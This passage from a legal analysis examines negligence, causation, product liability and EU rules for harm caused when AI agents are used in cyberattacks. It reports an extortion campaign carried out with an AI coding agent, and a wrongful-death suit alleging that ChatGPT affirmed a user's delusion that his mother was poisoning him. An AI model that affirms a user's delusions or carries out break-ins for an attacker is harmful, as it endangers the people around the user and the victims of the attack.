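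Custom therefore helps victims more than it helps defendants. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts treat a company's failure to follow safety customs as strong evidence of negligence, while compliance with regulations is usually necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. For example, if other providers suspend an account within an hour of detecting a break-in, a victim can use that as strong evidence against a provider that takes a day. Even if every provider takes a day, the victim can still try to prove that an hour was feasible.

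A provider's own safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities, is another source of evidence. Suppose the clinic's provider had promised that a person would review every serious flag within four hours. Courts generally let juries see a company's own rules, because they show what the company thought was feasible, but breaking those rules is not automatically negligent. If it were, a company that promised more than the law required would be in a worse position than a competitor that promised nothing.

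Two US states now require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents: California, under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York, under its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Neither act gives victims a right to sue, but violating a safety statute can prove carelessness, under a doctrine called *negligence per se*, if the legislature meant the statute to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. SB 53 addresses catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so the clinic could hardly rely on the doctrine, though the victims of an attack that shut down a region's hospitals might be able to.

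The clinic can still use what the statutes make companies publish. If a provider's framework describes a way to detect large cyberattacks, the provider will find it hard to argue that it could not have detected a small one. The clinic could also cite SB 53's legislative findings, which call for developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that malicious misuse gets relatively little attention in the AI Act, while the code requires extensive measures against it. An American court would not enforce the code, but a victim could use it to show which precautions were feasible and, if enough companies had signed it, customary. A provider would look bad if it had told European regulators it monitored for misuse but had not done so in California.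 Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's influence over such standards could weaken them, but a company that complied with a weak code could still lose under *The T.J. Hooper*.

Fathom objects that negligence law leaves the standard of care to non-expert judges and juries who decide only after someone has been hurt. A juror might have to judge which tests a company should have run ten years earlier, in a field that has since changed completely. The objection is strong when the dispute is about how to train a model, but weaker when it is about a warning left unread for a day, because a juror can understand that without knowing how the model works.

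Judges may eventually get guidance from the American Law Institute, which approved a project in October 2024 to set out principles for assigning responsibility for harm caused by AI (American Law Institute, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). Such principles can look further ahead than the institute's restatements, according to an interview with Mark Geistfeld, who is working on the project (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Like the restatements, they will not bind any court.

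### Would the attack have happened anyway?

Under the *but-for test*, a defendant's carelessness caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. So besides proving that the attacker used the agent, the clinic has to show that the provider would have cut the attacker off in time if someone had read the flag, and that this would have prevented the harm. The first is easy to show because the flag appeared a day before the copying began. The second is harder because the attacker could have opened an account with another company.

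Suppose that 100 clinics each lose $100,000 in attacks that a careful provider would have blocked. Many of the blocked attackers would have switched to another agent, so each clinic would still have had a 60 percent chance of being hit. The chance that the provider's carelessness caused any one clinic's loss is therefore only 40 percent. No clinic can show that carelessness was more likely than not the cause, so all 100 lose their claims, although the provider caused about 40 of the losses. The second row below shows the result if attackers find it somewhat harder to switch.

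| Chance that each clinic would have been hit anyway | Losses the provider caused | Damages under the ordinary rule | Damages under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | about $4 million | $0 | $4 million |
| 40% | about $6 million | $10 million | $6 million |

Under the ordinary rule, the provider pays nothing in one case and too much in the other. A modest disagreement between experts about the attackers' alternatives could decide whether it owes $10 million or nothing. Because the but-for test changes only the defendant's conduct, the provider also benefits if its competitors are careless.

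*Proportional liability* would instead make the provider pay each clinic in proportion to the probability that the provider caused its loss. At 40 percent, each clinic would receive $40,000. The provider would then pay for about as much harm as it caused, which gives it the right incentive to take care. This is less fair to the clinics, since about 60 would be paid for losses the provider did not cause, while the other 40 would get less than half of what they deserve. But nobody can tell which clinics the provider harmed, and under the ordinary rule none of them would receive anything.

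Some courts already do something similar for patients. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis had reduced a lung cancer patient's chance of surviving five years from 39 to 25 percent. Washington's Supreme Court let his estate sue, although he would probably have died anyway. Most courts that accept such claims limit them to medical malpractice, and a California appeals court rejected them entirely in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991). The House of Lords also rejected one in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), so a victim in England would have the same difficulty.

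*Market-share liability* is a less useful precedent. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women who had developed tumors after their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy could not find out which manufacturer had made the pills. The California Supreme Court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. The clinic, by contrast, may know whose agent broke in but be unable to prove that it would have been safe otherwise.

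Courts also sometimes relax the proof of causation when there is strong evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital told a woman to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it increases the chance of a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence claims against AI developers will often fail because victims can't show that better testing would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that Weil overlooks decisions like *Zuchowicz*, and expects judges to give some leeway on causation to victims who have shown a serious breach, including when a model may have enabled a cyberattack.

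Calabresi's reasoning would help the clinic show that reading the flag would have stopped this session. It helps less with the question of substitutes, because a hospital patient who is given the right dose does not look for a double dose elsewhere. On that question, the clinic needs evidence about whether this particular attacker would have switched to another product, not just whether he could have. An impatient extortionist might have moved on to an easier target, and even a short delay could matter if the clinic was due to install its software update that week. The attacker in Mexico used two companies' products, which may mean either that he could easily replace one with the other or that he needed both.

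### When a crime ends the provider's responsibility

Even if the provider's carelessness was a but-for cause, the provider can argue that the attacker's crime was a *superseding cause*, a later act that relieves earlier actors of responsibility. Courts often treated deliberate crimes this way in older decisions. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to do so only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Most US courts allow claims for carelessly enabling foreseeable misuse, according to the summary of a RAND report reproduced in Barnold Law's *AI Liability* (2024), though states may differ.

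There is also an exception in section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, under which a criminal act does not free a defendant from liability if the likelihood of such an act was one of the hazards that made the defendant negligent. A bank's duty to lock its vault against thieves would have little point if the bank were excused because a thief came in.

New York's highest court applied this idea in *Nallan v. Helmsley-Spear* (1980). An unknown gunman shot a man in the lobby of a Manhattan office building while the attendant was away from his post. The court held that the shooting did not automatically free the building's owners from liability, because an attack on a visitor was the kind of danger an attendant might have prevented. The provider's filter was also meant to detect break-ins, so a break-in can hardly excuse the provider's failure to read what the filter found.

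The exception covers only the hazards that made the conduct careless. Suppose the attacker sells the clinic's records, and a buyer uses a patient's address to find and assault her. Keeping patients' addresses private is not usually the reason for guarding against network break-ins, so a court might well decide that the assault was too remote. A patient who suffers identity theft has a better case, because that is a familiar consequence of stolen records.

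A provider might also blame the agent. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (2017) reports a suggestion that a learning system's experiences could make its behavior so unpredictable that courts might treat those experiences as a superseding cause. Choi finds the argument unpersuasive because a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls probably remains responsible for it. The argument is especially weak when a user directs the attack, because the agent did what the user wanted.

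### The provider has the evidence

The clinic's argument about causation depends on the provider's logs, which would show when the filter flagged the session and perhaps whether the man had talked about using another model. Lior (2024) observes in *Holding AI Accountable* that legal scholars have largely avoided causation because it is so hard to tell whether an accident involved AI or was caused by it.

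A clinic that only suspects an agent was involved may not have enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss, so it may never see the provider's logs. If it can identify the provider, it should immediately send a written demand to preserve them. A court would probably not fault a company for deleting logs on an ordinary thirty-day schedule before it has any reason to expect a lawsuit. If the company deletes them after that point to hide them, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavorable to the company.

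Sometimes evidence is missing because of the defendant's carelessness. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool in Palm Springs, and nobody saw what happened. The law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or post a sign warning that there was none, and it had done neither. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A victim could make the same argument against a provider that kept no usable records of what its agents did on other people's networks. Accepting that argument would not make every provider with incomplete logs liable. A provider would have to disprove causation only if its carelessness had created the uncertainty.

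Ramakrishnan identifies a troubling incentive for companies to publish models for anyone to download, even though this is the riskier form of release. A company that runs a model on its own servers may have logs that connect the model to an attack, but there may be no such record for a published model, so causation can be harder to prove. He adds that under a negligence rule the company must also consider that the release itself might be careless.

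Logs of a single session do not show whether the company was careless in general. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that secrecy about safety measures and testing makes it hard to establish liability when harm occurs. They propose systematic safety documentation, modeled partly on nuclear energy and aviation software. For the clinic, the useful documents would be those recording how many flags the filter produced, how many people read them and what managers knew about the backlog. (The EU's new product liability rules make it easier for some claimants to obtain such evidence.)

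### Which losses count

The *economic loss rule* may be the most serious obstacle for victims of cyberattacks. Negligence law compensates people for bodily injury, damaged property and financial losses that follow from either, but usually not for financial loss alone. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a construction crew carelessly cut the cable that supplied a factory with electricity. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory £368 for metal that was spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It refused £1,767 for the profit on four more batches that the factory could not make while the power was off.

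Courts defend the rule mainly because financial losses can spread without limit and because businesses can protect themselves by contract. The California Supreme Court relied on the first reason in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), when it refused to compensate businesses that had lost customers because a months-long gas leak had driven residents away. The second reason does not apply to victims of an agent, who had no chance to bargain with its provider. The first is also weaker when the attacker picked out the victim and the agent's logs contain the victim's name. A supplier that loses money because the victim stopped placing orders is more like the businesses near the gas leak.

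Suppose an attacker uses an agent to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because a monitor stops working. Her family has suffered a loss that negligence law plainly recognizes. In Alabama, Teiranni Kidd sued Springhill Medical Center over the death of her baby, alleging that a ransomware attack in 2019 had left staff without fetal heart-rate displays they needed during the birth. The hospital denied wrongdoing. A suit against an agent's provider would involve the same kind of injury, but the family would have to trace the death back to the provider through both the hospital and the attacker.

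The hospital can probably recover only some of its own losses. If the attack physically ruins a scanner, the hospital can probably recover the cost of the scanner and the income lost while it was out of use. It is unclear whether the hospital can recover for erased data, because courts in insurance cases have disagreed about whether losing data or the use of a computer counts as physical damage. The hospital probably cannot recover income from appointments it canceled because its booking system was offline, since that loss resembles the lost profit on the four batches of steel.

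Patients whose records were copied have suffered no physical harm, but Choi notes that data breaches have become an exception to the economic loss rule. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves stole information about 62,000 employees of a Pennsylvania hospital system and used it to file false tax returns. The state's Supreme Court let the employees sue the hospital system, which had required them to provide the information and had stored it carelessly. Patients could make a similar argument against the hospital. The argument is weaker against the provider, which never asked for their records or promised to keep them safe. Federal courts also require a concrete harm, and under *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the risk of future identity theft alone is not enough for damages.

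The attacker in the Claude Code extortion campaign demanded ransoms to keep stolen data off the internet. A firm that pays such a ransom has lost only money, so its negligence claim would usually fail. A hospital that pays to get its ventilators working again has a better argument. Under section 919 of the *Restatement (Second)*, a person whose protected interests are endangered by someone else's tort can recover money reasonably spent to prevent the harm. The hospital would argue that it paid to prevent injuries and should not be worse off than if it had let them happen. Its claim would be weaker if the payment broke US sanctions law, as payments to some criminal groups do.

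These distinctions have little to do with how badly the provider behaved. The same unread flag could lead to full liability if the agent disabled a ventilator and to none if it copied a database. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty covering economic harm would narrow the gap, but he rejects a general duty to avoid causing financial loss as far too broad. French law has no general rule against recovering purely financial losses. It requires instead that the loss be certain and directly caused, so a ransom payment would not be excluded there just because the loss was financial. In England, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability for AI*, an expert group has been consulting on how negligence applies to physical and economic harm from AI, but its role is not to propose policy reforms.

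### The victim's own poor security

The attacker got in through software that the clinic had put off updating, and the provider will ask the jury to reduce the clinic's damages for that reason. In most states, a careless victim's compensation is reduced by its share of the fault. If a hospital has $1 million in recoverable losses and a jury finds it 30 percent at fault for leaving a known flaw open for six months, the hospital receives $700,000. Many states give nothing to a victim who is mostly to blame, and a few, including Maryland and Virginia, give nothing to a victim who was careless at all. California has neither cutoff.

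What counts as careless security depends on the victim. A jury could expect a large hospital to install a critical update within days, but a clinic with no technical staff may reasonably take longer. Agents that find flaws quickly also leave everyone less time to fix them. If a provider argues that the victim left a flaw open too long by taking two weeks to fix it, the provider should have to explain why it took a day to read a warning that someone was exploiting that flaw.

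The hospital's carelessness would not normally reduce its patients' damages, since they had no control over its computers, but it does give them a second defendant. Mukherjee and Chang propose mapping the connections between people, companies and AI systems in a graph to help courts divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. The graph could show who could have stopped the attack at each stage, though a jury would still have to decide how much each failure mattered.

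The attacker deserves most of the blame, but usually can't be made to pay. If the jury may assign him a share of the fault, the provider's share could become very small. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a California jury assigned 75 percent of the fault for a shooting outside a bar to the gunman, 20 percent to the bar and 5 percent to the victim. The bar had to pay only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. For financial losses such as medical bills, California lets a victim collect the whole amount from any one defendant, less the victim's own share. *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997) arose after a gunman shot a man in a store's parking lot in Florida. The state's Supreme Court did not let the businesses that had failed to provide adequate security reduce their liability by assigning part of the fault to the criminal they should have guarded against.

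## Product liability and strict liability for bystanders

Unlike negligence, *strict liability* does not require a victim to prove that anyone was careless. US law imposes it on companies that sell defective products and on people who carry out abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. The victim of an attack would probably try product liability first, because one court has applied it to a chatbot. She would have to show that the agent is a product and that its design was defective.

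### Is an agent a product?

The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability defines a product as tangible personal property, plus things like electricity that people sell and use in much the same way. Courts generally don't count ideas as products. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three students killed at a Kentucky school blamed the video games, film and websites that the teenage killer had enjoyed. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim. Software has some features of a machine and some of a book.

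In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia complained both about what chatbot characters had told her son and about the design of the app, which did not check users' ages or let them report problems. Judge Anne Conway ruled in 2025 that the app could be a product where the claim arose from defects in it, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She discussed *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which someone struck by a Lyft driver sued over the driver's app, alleging that it had distracted the driver. The Florida trial court held that the app was a product.

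Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, presents *Garcia* as extending to AI the reasoning courts had used for social media. A Missouri appeals court also treated Lyft's app as a product in *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), a suit over a driver killed by his passengers. But a California state judge decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, and let the plaintiffs continue only with negligence claims. *Garcia* does not bind other courts, and the parties settled before any appeal.

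The law professor Eric Goldman calls Conway's distinction illusory, arguing in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This is a good criticism when the alleged danger is a chatbot's words, but it has less force when an agent runs commands on a clinic's server, because the agent has then done more than express an idea. Product liability therefore fits a directed attack better than assisted planning, where a murder plan typed out for a user looks more like the contents of a book.

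Conway also let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component, because Google had allegedly supplied the underlying model and helped build it into the app. Goldman worries that anyone who licenses a model could become strictly liable for whatever other companies make with it. Under the usual rule, a component's maker is liable only if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the final product defective. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer of a sound model liable for a wrong diagnosis after a university had carelessly retrained the model to diagnose rare diseases. A provider could make the same argument about a deployer that had removed the provider's safeguards.

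Product liability also covers only things that a company sells or distributes commercially. Ramakrishnan notes that if a thief steals a model from a badly guarded server and attacks people with it, the victims have to sue in negligence. They would have some support from *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the Florida Supreme Court recognized a duty to guard laboratory anthrax against theft by someone who might kill with it.

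### Why a bystander can sue

In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a nearly new Rambler swerved across a California highway and hit an oncoming car. The people in the other car had bought nothing from American Motors, but the California Supreme Court let them sue on the same terms as the Rambler's owner. It reasoned that bystanders deserve more protection than buyers, if anything, because they can't inspect the car or choose a reputable maker as a buyer can. Florida's Supreme Court adopted the same rule in *West v. Caterpillar* (1976), after a reversing road grader killed a pedestrian.

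*Elmore* removes the objection that the clinic never dealt with the provider. But product liability, like negligence, usually excludes purely financial loss, so the clinic still could not recover most of its $100,000 loss. *Elmore* would help a patient more if she were injured when an attack shut down her ventilator. She would still have to overcome the fact that the attacker intended the agent to break in, unlike the Rambler's driver, who crashed by accident.

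### Two tests for a defective design

A flaw that affects every copy of a model is a *design defect*. California courts recognize two ways to prove one, which the state's Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978).

Under the *consumer expectations test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. This test works well for a car that swerves by itself but badly for a directed attack, because the agent did what its user expected. In *Gaines-Tabb*, the Oklahoma City bombing case, the court rejected the victims' defect claim because they could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Victims of a 1993 shooting on a Long Island commuter train lost a similar claim against a maker of hollow-point bullets in *McCarthy v. Olin* (1997) because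 the bullets had worked as designed.

Ramakrishnan objects that the injured person's reasonable expectations should count, not the buyer's. A victim can also argue that buyers have expectations about other people's safety. Car buyers expect not to run over pedestrians, and a subscriber who has read that an agent refuses to attack networks would be surprised to see it attack a hospital. But *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limits the test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Few jurors have such experience with filters that detect break-ins, so a judge might not let them apply the test.

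The *risk-utility test* is whether the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many states require the victim to identify a *reasonable alternative design* that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. In California, by contrast, once the victim proves that the design was a substantial factor in causing her harm, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what disadvantages it would have had.

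A plausible alternative to the clinic's agent would pause automatically when a filter detects a probable break-in and resume when the user shows that he has permission. Suppose each mistaken pause costs an honest customer $50 and a real attack costs its victim $100,000.

- If one flag in 500 is real, the provider interrupts 499 honest sessions to stop one attack. That costs about $25,000, so the automatic pause is worth having.
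- If one flag in 10,000 is real, it interrupts 9,999 honest sessions. That costs about $500,000, so the existing design is better.

The provider has the data on false alarms, and under California's rule, a jury that cannot tell which case applies should find for the victim.

The automatic pause also helps the clinic base a product claim on its best evidence, the unread flag. Ramakrishnan points out that when people must do the monitoring, their failure to do it is not a flaw in the model's design. Even an automated monitor might not be part of the product if the provider runs it separately and it never communicates with the agent. He considers it undesirable for liability to depend on such engineering details, and prefers negligence because it lets a jury consider the software and the staff together.

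The clinic should plead both negligence and product liability. California courts do not let a jury find that a company designed a product negligently if the jury also finds that the design was not defective, as General Motors' 1998 appeal over its Blazer showed. So the clinic should base its negligence claim on the staff who ignored the flag and its product claim on the missing pause, so that losing one does not defeat the other.

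### Warnings that the victim never sees

A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. This helps people who would have used the product differently if they had known its dangers. To make such claims easier to prove, some courts presume that people would have followed an adequate warning. Nobody could sensibly presume this about an extortionist, because a warning that the agent can break into networks would describe the capability he wants.

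Warning the victim isn't much better. The provider doesn't know whom a user will attack, and a public statement that criminals use agents gives a clinic nothing specific to do. A message to an identified victim about a particular attack would be a warning about a person, which falls under *Tarasoff* rather than product liability.

A provider will also argue that the attacker misused the product and broke its terms of service. In California, misuse excuses a manufacturer only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Deliberate violence can be foreseeable. In *Price v. Blaine Kern Artista* (1995), an entertainer was wearing an oversized George Bush head when a stranger pushed him, and the weight of the head injured his neck. Nevada's Supreme Court let him sue over the lack of a safety harness, because a maker of political caricatures could expect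 somebody to attack the person wearing one.

Extortion with an agent is now plainly foreseeable, so a victim can defeat the misuse defense but must also show that the agent was defective. A kitchen knife is not defective just because its use in a robbery is foreseeable. To show a defect, the victim must identify a safer design that the provider could have used.

### The death of Suzanne Adams

On August 5, 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT. Adams was 83 and, according to her estate, had never used it.

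The estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft in a San Francisco state court that December. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) describe it as the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*. ChatGPT allegedly agreed with Soelberg that a printer was spying on him, and that his mother and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's air vents. The estate argues that OpenAI made GPT-4o emotionally expressive and quick to agree with users, and instructed it not to challenge false premises. It also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week to release the model a day before a Google product, and that Microsoft approved the release knowing this.

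The estate claims strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. It also brings a *survival action*, which covers claims Adams could have brought had she lived. It asks for damages and a court order requiring safeguards. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to distress, but did not address the merits when the estate sued.

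A consumer expectations argument is much stronger here than in a directed attack. Soelberg did not ask for a machine that would mislead him about his mother, and an ordinary user would not expect one. The estate can also point to GPT-5 as an alternative design. OpenAI released it two days after the killing and had designed it partly to reduce flattery and excessive agreement. Since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's state courts, unlike federal courts, have admitted evidence of later improvements in strict liability cases.

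Causation is harder to prove. Collins and colleagues report that the chats Soelberg posted online contain no specific conversation about killing Adams, and that OpenAI had refused to give her estate the full history. OpenAI can argue that he was already unstable and might have attacked her without any chatbot. The estate would answer that the design only had to be a substantial factor in her death, not the sole cause. The estate's claim against Microsoft is also uncertain, because product liability normally applies to companies that make or distribute a product, and approving a partner's release may not count as either.

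Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's own estate, sued OpenAI in federal court on December 29, 2025, alleging that ChatGPT's design contributed to his suicide. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause her case because of the state suit. Federal courts give way to a parallel state case only in exceptional circumstances. Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in hers, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

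Seeborg's reasons matter for bystanders in general. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it did so in a way that caused her son's. OpenAI might also have known about one danger and not the other, which would affect its duty to warn. A company that has tested a chatbot for suicide risk could therefore still be liable for failing to consider the people around the user.

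The court did not decide in that order whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it was defective. By then the Adams suit had joined other chatbot cases in coordinated proceedings in California's courts, and neither estate had won or lost on the merits. A victory for the Adams estate would help bystanders, but it would not prove much about directed attacks, because her estate alleges that ChatGPT led a user to see his mother as an enemy. The man who attacked the clinic needed no persuading and chose his target for money.

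### Europe's new directive

The European Union has settled by statute much of what American courts are still debating. Its new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. An agent released earlier stays under the old rules, at least until its provider substantially modifies it. The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's machine or the maker's servers, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

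Any *natural person* (a human being, not a company) can claim without having bought or used the product. The test for a defect is whether the product provides the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts are to consider what the public at large may expect, so the European test avoids the American problem of looking only at the buyer.

The directive also helps with evidence. If a claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if

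- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes a claimant's case excessively difficult to prove, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut each presumption. Access to the logs might help someone attacked with an agent more than all the presumptions together.

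Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce a company's liability to the victim for a defective product. The company may recover a share from the third party, but the victim does not have to wait for the company to find that person. The preamble gives the example of a hacker who exploits a security hole in a product. The defect in that example is in the product attacked, not in the tool used to attack it. Someone attacked with an agent still has to prove that the agent was defective, and the preamble may make this difficult. It extends foreseeable use to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a worker's lapse of concentration, which is very different from extortion. The victim's best argument is that the public is entitled to expect an agent not to break into hospitals, whoever asks it to.

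The directive's list of compensable losses excludes most of what a cyberattack costs.

| Loss after an attack on a clinic | Compensable if the agent was defective? |
|---|---|
| Patient injured when a ventilator stops | Yes |
| Patient's medically recognized psychological illness | Yes |
| Private files erased from a patient's own computer | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| Patient's records copied but not damaged | No, because a breach of privacy alone does not count |
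| Clinic's ruined scanner | No, because only professionals use it |
| Clinic's ransom and canceled appointments | No, because the loss is purely financial |

Under the directive, a company cannot claim. A doctor who owned her practice personally could claim, but not for equipment or data she used for work. The directive is meant to protect people rather than businesses, and it makes no exception for businesses that, like the clinic, had no chance to bargain with the provider.

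The clinic would have to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier for both businesses and individuals. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed a link between a company's fault and the system's output. The proposal did not cover harm from a human decision when the AI had only given information or advice, so it would have done little for victims of attacks that an AI only helped plan. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

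England still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European rules. It protects bystanders but defines a product as "any goods or electricity", which makes a claim over an online agent doubtful. In Canada's common-law provinces, people injured by a defective product generally have to prove negligence.

### A federal product law for the United States?

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Victims would no longer have to argue over whether *Garcia* was right, but they would still have to show what was wrong with the design, which is the harder question in a directed attack.

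The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Interest in the subject has grown since agents began attacking companies on their own. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties are pushing to make both the makers and the users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable when people misuse them.

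### Weil's case for going further

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who doubts that negligence can deal with AI, would not require a defect. He argues that courts or legislatures should treat developing and releasing the most advanced systems as *abnormally dangerous*, so that developers pay for the resulting harm however careful they were. In his 2026 manuscript *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, he argues that courts in negligence cases examine precautions, not the decision to carry on an activity. If nobody knows how to prevent a model from behaving dangerously, a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken, and the victim loses.

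Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court similarly held that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to take. A developer that told a jury it had released a model whose dangers it could not control would risk punitive damages.

Weil's rule has little support in existing law when it comes to misuse. Under section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when "all actors" take reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Blasting qualifies because rocks may hit a house even if everyone on the site is careful. An attack with an agent requires a user who means to do harm, so not all actors are taking care. Courts have refused to apply the doctrine to gun sellers for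 much the same reason. Agents are also coming into common usage, so Weil probably needs a legislature to adopt his rule.

Weil's second proposal concerns disasters too large for any company to pay for. A developer with $5 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe than a $10 billion one, since either would bankrupt it. Weil would therefore add punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger, even if the developer was not malicious or reckless. Suppose that a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a related $1 trillion catastrophe.

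- Expected harm from the catastrophe: $1 trillion ÷ 100,000 = $10 million
- Punitive damages needed in the smaller case: $10 million ÷ 1% = $1 billion

This penalty would make the developer take the catastrophe into account before it happened, but it is 100 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and a tenfold error in that estimate would change the penalty tenfold.

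### The coding tutor and the email tool

Ramakrishnan tests strict liability for misuse with two examples. In the first, a model teaches programming so well that a complete beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal the contents. In the second, a model makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malicious software to many more computers. Nothing is wrong with either model, and the ability that helped the criminal is the same one that makes the model useful. He finds it highly implausible that the developers should have to pay, but a general rule of strict liability would require it.

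Ramakrishnan argues that a general technology produces large benefits its maker does not collect. Suppose an email feature is worth $100 million a year to society, causes $30 million of harm through misuse and earns its provider $10 million. If the provider had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $20 million a year, so it would remove the feature and leave society $70 million a year worse off. Negligence law avoids this result because a provider that took reasonable care pays nothing. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has already driven some valuable products, such as vaccines, off the market or reduced their supply.

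But the argument depends on who receives the other $90 million. If it goes to customers, the provider can charge them $20 million more and keep the feature. Its competitors would face the same liability, so they could not easily undercut it. Customers would then pay for the harm that comes with a service they enjoy, just as Fletcher thought motorists should pay for harm to pedestrians. But the provider cannot charge people who benefit without being its customers, such as everyone whose phone is safer because a researcher used an agent to find a flaw. The argument is therefore stronger for security research than for email, where the senders get much of the benefit.

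Weil answers that governments should subsidize AI development that benefits outsiders. Ramakrishnan objects that even a heavily subsidized developer would save money by refusing any request that might lead to a claim. He argues that only a subsidy for specific capabilities in specific circumstances would correct this, and he doubts that any government could administer one. His objection seems right, because a tax credit would not make an AI company more willing to tell a parent the safe dose of a common medicine.

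He also argues that strict liability gives companies near insolvency too little reason to be careful. In one of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three levels of safety. The last two columns follow from his figures.

| Safety measures | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Cost plus expected liability | Cost plus expected harm to society |
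|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

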